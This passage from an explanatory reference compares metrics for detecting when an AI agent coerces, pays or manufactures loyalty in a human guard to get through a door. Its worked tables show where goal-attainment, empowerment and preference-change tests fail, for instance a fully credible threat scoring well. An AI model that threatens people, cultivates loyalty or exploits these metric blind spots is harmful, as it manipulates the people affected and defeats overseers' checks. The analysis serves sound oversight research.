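Several of the axioms determine the form of the formula. For example, it uses a logarithm because a person's power in two unrelated situations must add up. Two other axioms matter more for Boulding's three kinds. One makes capability depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, which leaves out the guard's reasons for complying. The other makes all goals count equally, so swapping the capabilities for any two goals leaves the score unchanged. This means the AI doesn't have to guess or judge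 what people want, but an outcome nobody would choose gets as much weight as one everybody hopes for.

### The access case from the guard's side

The following calculation is this reference's own, not Heitzig and Potham's. Suppose the night can end in four ways: the door stays closed and the guard is unharmed, the door is open and the guard is unpaid, the door is open and the guard is paid, or the release of the letters harms the guard. Each ending is one goal. The exponent is 2, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow when the time is limited. Opening the door always prevents the harm, and a guard who is offered money can refuse it and still open the door.

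| What the agent does | Closed, unharmed | Open, unpaid | Open, paid | Harmed | Guard's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Makes a threat it carries out half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits |
| Offers payment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Appeals to loyalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Makes a threat it always carries out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

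The second and third rows are encouraging because the threat lowers the guard's score and the offer of payment raises it. The measures of the agent's own power, by contrast, either gave the two the same score or ranked the offer last.

However, a guard's loyalty to the agent does not change the score, even if the agent spent months manufacturing it, because a devoted guard could still keep the door shut.

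A modeller could make loyalty count by treating it as a habit, because both versions of the measure allow for people who pursue their goals imperfectly. Suppose a guard who means to keep the door shut still opens it one time in five when the agent asks, because saying yes has become automatic. The capability for "closed, unharmed" falls to 0.8, and the guard's power falls to log₂ 1.64 = 0.71 bits. The score therefore depends on whether the modeller treats loyalty as an obstacle to the guard's goals or as one of them.

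The last row of the table is more troubling because the guard's score goes back up to 1 bit when the agent always carries out its threat, even though this is worse for the guard than a threat carried out half the time. The score rises because the guard can now be certain of being harmed by refusing, which the measure counts as another attainable goal. If *p* is the chance that the agent carries out the threat, the sum inside the logarithm is (1 − *p*)² + 1 + *p*², which is lowest when *p* is one half. An AI that had to threaten someone while keeping that person's score high would do best to make the threat completely credible.

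One remedy is to remove "harmed" from the list of goals. The guard's power then falls to 0.32 bits under the uncertain threat and to 0 under the certain one, as it should. But this conflicts with the 2025 version, which requires every possible course of events to satisfy at least one goal. Somebody would also have to decide which outcomes are bad enough to leave out. Merging goals can make things worse. If "door closed" were a single goal whether or not the guard was harmed, the guard could always attain it, and no threat would lower the score.

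Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance when the list divides some goals more finely than others. They suggest that an AI could weight each goal by how likely people are to hold it. If harm had a weight of 1 per cent and the other three goals 33 per cent each, the certain threat would lower the guard's score by 0.96 bits. Weighting goals this way is a sensible way to correct the measure for threats, but it won't help with loyalty if the weights come from what people want now, because an AI may already have changed what they want.

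The value of an offer depends on whether the guard can rely on it. In the 2025 version, people plan as if the AI will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. A guard who wants to be paid sees no choice that guarantees payment, so picks at random among keeping the door shut, opening it for nothing and opening it for money. If the agent does pay, the guard's capability for "open, paid" is 1/3, and the offer raises the guard's power to only 1.08 bits, compared with 1.58 for a binding promise. Heitzig and Potham chose this worst-case assumption to give AI systems a reason to make commitments, and don't present it as realistic.

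Adding people together can hide a threat too. The 2026 version combines the scores of a group like this:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I)

A higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. When ξ is 1, two guards with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0, and it stays at exactly 0 if the agent makes the uncertain threat to one and offers payment to the other. When ξ is 2, the same threat and offer lower the combined score from 1 bit to 0.85. An overseer looking for threats should therefore check each person's score as well as the total.

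Both versions also list a possible side effect relevant to integrative power. An AI trying to raise people's scores might give them false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI has been honest.

### Influence without attainment

Some researchers have built AI assistants that try to raise their users' empowerment, which avoids having to list any goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that empowerment and goal attainment are related, but only in one direction:

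a minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passed on by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a person is equally likely to hold any of several goals, no two of which can come true together. If the person usually attains the goal they pursue, an observer can usually tell from the outcome which goal it was. That information can reach the outcome only through the person's actions, so the actions must carry at least that much information to the outcome. Empowerment is the most information any actions could carry to the outcome, so it must be at least as large as goal revelation. For a person with two possible goals who attains whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time, empowerment is at least 0.53 bits.

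A person can have high empowerment and still get nothing they want in return. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has three steps in which to act and four possible goals, each to enter a particular room. One robot blocks the rooms and lets the person operate seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step, the person can flip one switch or wait, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other robot disables the switches and opens the rooms. The person can then enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter any, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches and leave the person unable to attain any of the four goals. By the same reasoning, an agent that took over the guard's door could offset the guard's loss of empowerment by providing enough light switches.

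High goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. If somebody crosses the wires of two buttons on a control panel, an observer who knows about the wiring learns as much about the person's goal from the outcome as before, but the person always gets the wrong result. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, revelation is 0.9 bits with either wiring, while crossing the wires reduces the chance of attaining the goal from 90 per cent to 0.

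These cases are deliberately extreme. The measures agreed more often in simulations of 1,000 random environments without useless switches or crossed wires. Even there, empowerment and goal revelation gave the highest score to the same situation out of fifty only 57.8 per cent of the time.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show how to calculate a minimum for goal revelation from records of people using an AI system. The calculation uses how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals come true in an average session. If people succeed 90 per cent of the time and one goal in four comes true, the minimum is 1.37 bits. But if people never succeeded and one of the other listed goals always came true instead, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits. To tell whether users are losing power, one should therefore look at the success rate itself.

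The records would also have to show what each person was trying to do. If a log gives a guard's goal as "open the door", opening it counts as a success whether the guard is threatened or loyal. That is correct for a loyal guard, who now wants to open the door, but wrong for a threatened guard, who is trying to avoid harm.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

To detect manufactured loyalty, we need to know what the guard wanted before the agent began its work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's preferences as able to change over time and open to influence by an AI. In this model, the AI has influenced the person if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing.

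They also propose a test of whether an AI's conduct is "unambiguously desirable". The conduct passes only if the person would rate its result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing, under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The next table, also an original illustration, applies the test to a guard whom the agent might befriend. A befriended guard counts half of the agent's gain when rating a result. Getting in is worth 10 units to the agent, less any payment it makes.

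| What the agent does to get in | Guard's rating before any friendship | Guard's rating once befriended | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the guard | −4 | −4 + 5 = +1 | No |
| Pays 5 units | 5 − 4 = +1 | 5 − 4 + 2.5 = +3.5 | Yes |
| Befriends the guard, then asks | −4 | −4 + 5 = +1 | No |

The payment passes the first check, while the threat and the manufactured loyalty fail it with identical ratings. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence separates those two, because the threat gets the door open without changing how much the guard cares about the agent, while the manufactured loyalty works only by changing it. Together, the two checks distinguish all three routes in this example.

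Measuring a guard's preferences and approval wouldn't always distinguish integrative power from exchange. If the guard already respected an AI agent because the employer had put it in charge, the agent could get in by asking. The guard's preferences wouldn't change and the guard might approve of the result, as in a fair exchange. Only a record of whether the agent paid the guard would tell the two apart.

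The test can also reject influence that most people would welcome. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate each exposure to conspiracy material at −100 before he converts and +100 afterwards. An AI that maximised Bob's total moment-to-moment satisfaction would convert him, since three exposures are enough to outweigh the initial dissatisfaction. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. The AI could be coaxing Bob through a therapy that he dreads now and would value later. The numbers don't show which influence is legitimate, so somebody has to judge that.

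Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve. They found that each could either encourage bad influence or leave the AI doing little or nothing. Their own test has the second problem, because doing nothing always passes and is often the only option that does. This is serious for an AI that must choose its actions by the test, but less so for an inspector who uses the test to decide which cases to examine more closely.

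A baseline without the AI is hard to establish once the AI has been around for years. The timing of the comparison also matters, since the hospital that replaced its schedulers gained at first and became dependent only later. Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating people's power assuming the AI has some chance of breaking down. If that chance is 10 per cent, a hospital that can't schedule operations without the agent has a capability of 0.9 for scheduling them, while one that kept its own schedulers still has 1. This would let us detect the dependence before the agent tried to exploit it.

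They also suggest a rule that would let an AI act only if it didn't expect people's combined power to fall below its present level. This avoids having to imagine a world without the AI. But the standard falls over time as people lose power. For example, a hospital that has already lost its schedulers would start next year's comparison from that lower level.

### Checking whether people's wants have changed

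In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose letting AI systems change people's preferences, but only up to a limit. They measure the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under a chosen baseline, then cap that distance at each point in time and in total over the whole period. They treat the choice of baseline as a moral decision. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done, since teaching is supposed to change pupils' interests.

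But a cap on the size of the change doesn't limit its consequences. If getting in is worth 100 units to the agent, the guard will open the door after a rise in his rate of benevolence from 0 to 0.05.

Kanwal and Tran would also check whether the person later endorses what happened. This would catch the case of a guard who regrets opening the door, but miss that of a guard whose manufactured loyalty has lasted, because that guard will still endorse opening it.

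Researchers can measure changes in what people want, but they may miss them if they measure too late. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked briefly with one of three commercial chatbots acting as a thinking partner, while a control group saw fixed AI-written points. The chatbot users' values shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group's, but the difference had almost disappeared by the following task. Users' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict whose values had shifted, so an inspector couldn't have identified the affected users by asking what they thought of the AI.

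Longer contact may have more lasting effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after 28 days of conversations with AI, the share of participants who preferred to discuss personal issues with AI rather than a human rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. Preferences might have shifted without the conversations, so the comparison between participants assigned different topics is more informative. After allowing for initial preferences, the odds of preferring AI at the end were about three times as high for those assigned personal topics as for those assigned non-personal ones. This is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more inclined to confide in one, though it doesn't show that they would do the AI a favour.

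People need to be asked repeatedly what they want, because observing their behaviour isn't enough. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out that clicks and views record what people do, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. For example, a threatened guard and a loyal one might both open a door, but in an interview the threatened guard might admit to wishing they hadn't, if they weren't too frightened to say so.

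The owner of a single data centre would have trouble running such a check. A guard may grow fonder of an agent because the agent has cultivated the friendship or simply because they have worked together for a year. A company with 200 guards could give the agent to a randomly chosen half and compare how the two groups' attitudes changed. It would have to set this up before introducing the agent everywhere, because the comparison needs some guards who have no contact with it.

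| Test | What it can separate | What it misses | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's goal-attainment score | Uncertain threats from offers | Changes in what the guard wants, and certain threats if harm counts as a goal | A list of goals and a model of how the guard pursues them |
| The guard's empowerment | Situations where the guard has more or less influence | Whether that influence helps the guard attain any goal | Which states count as different, and how far ahead to look |
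| Success rates in usage records | People who get what they pursue from people who don't | Loyal guards who now want what the agent wants | What each person was pursuing |
| Carroll and colleagues' comparison with an inactive AI | Fair offers from threats and manufactured loyalty | The difference between threats and manufactured loyalty | What would have happened otherwise, and every set of preferences the person could come to have |
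| A check for changed preferences | Manufactured loyalty from threats and offers | Loyalty that existed already, and whether a change was for the better | Honest answers, and people without contact with the AI to compare with |
| Power if the AI broke down | Dependence from exchanges that people could still end | How the dependence arose | What people could still do without the AI |
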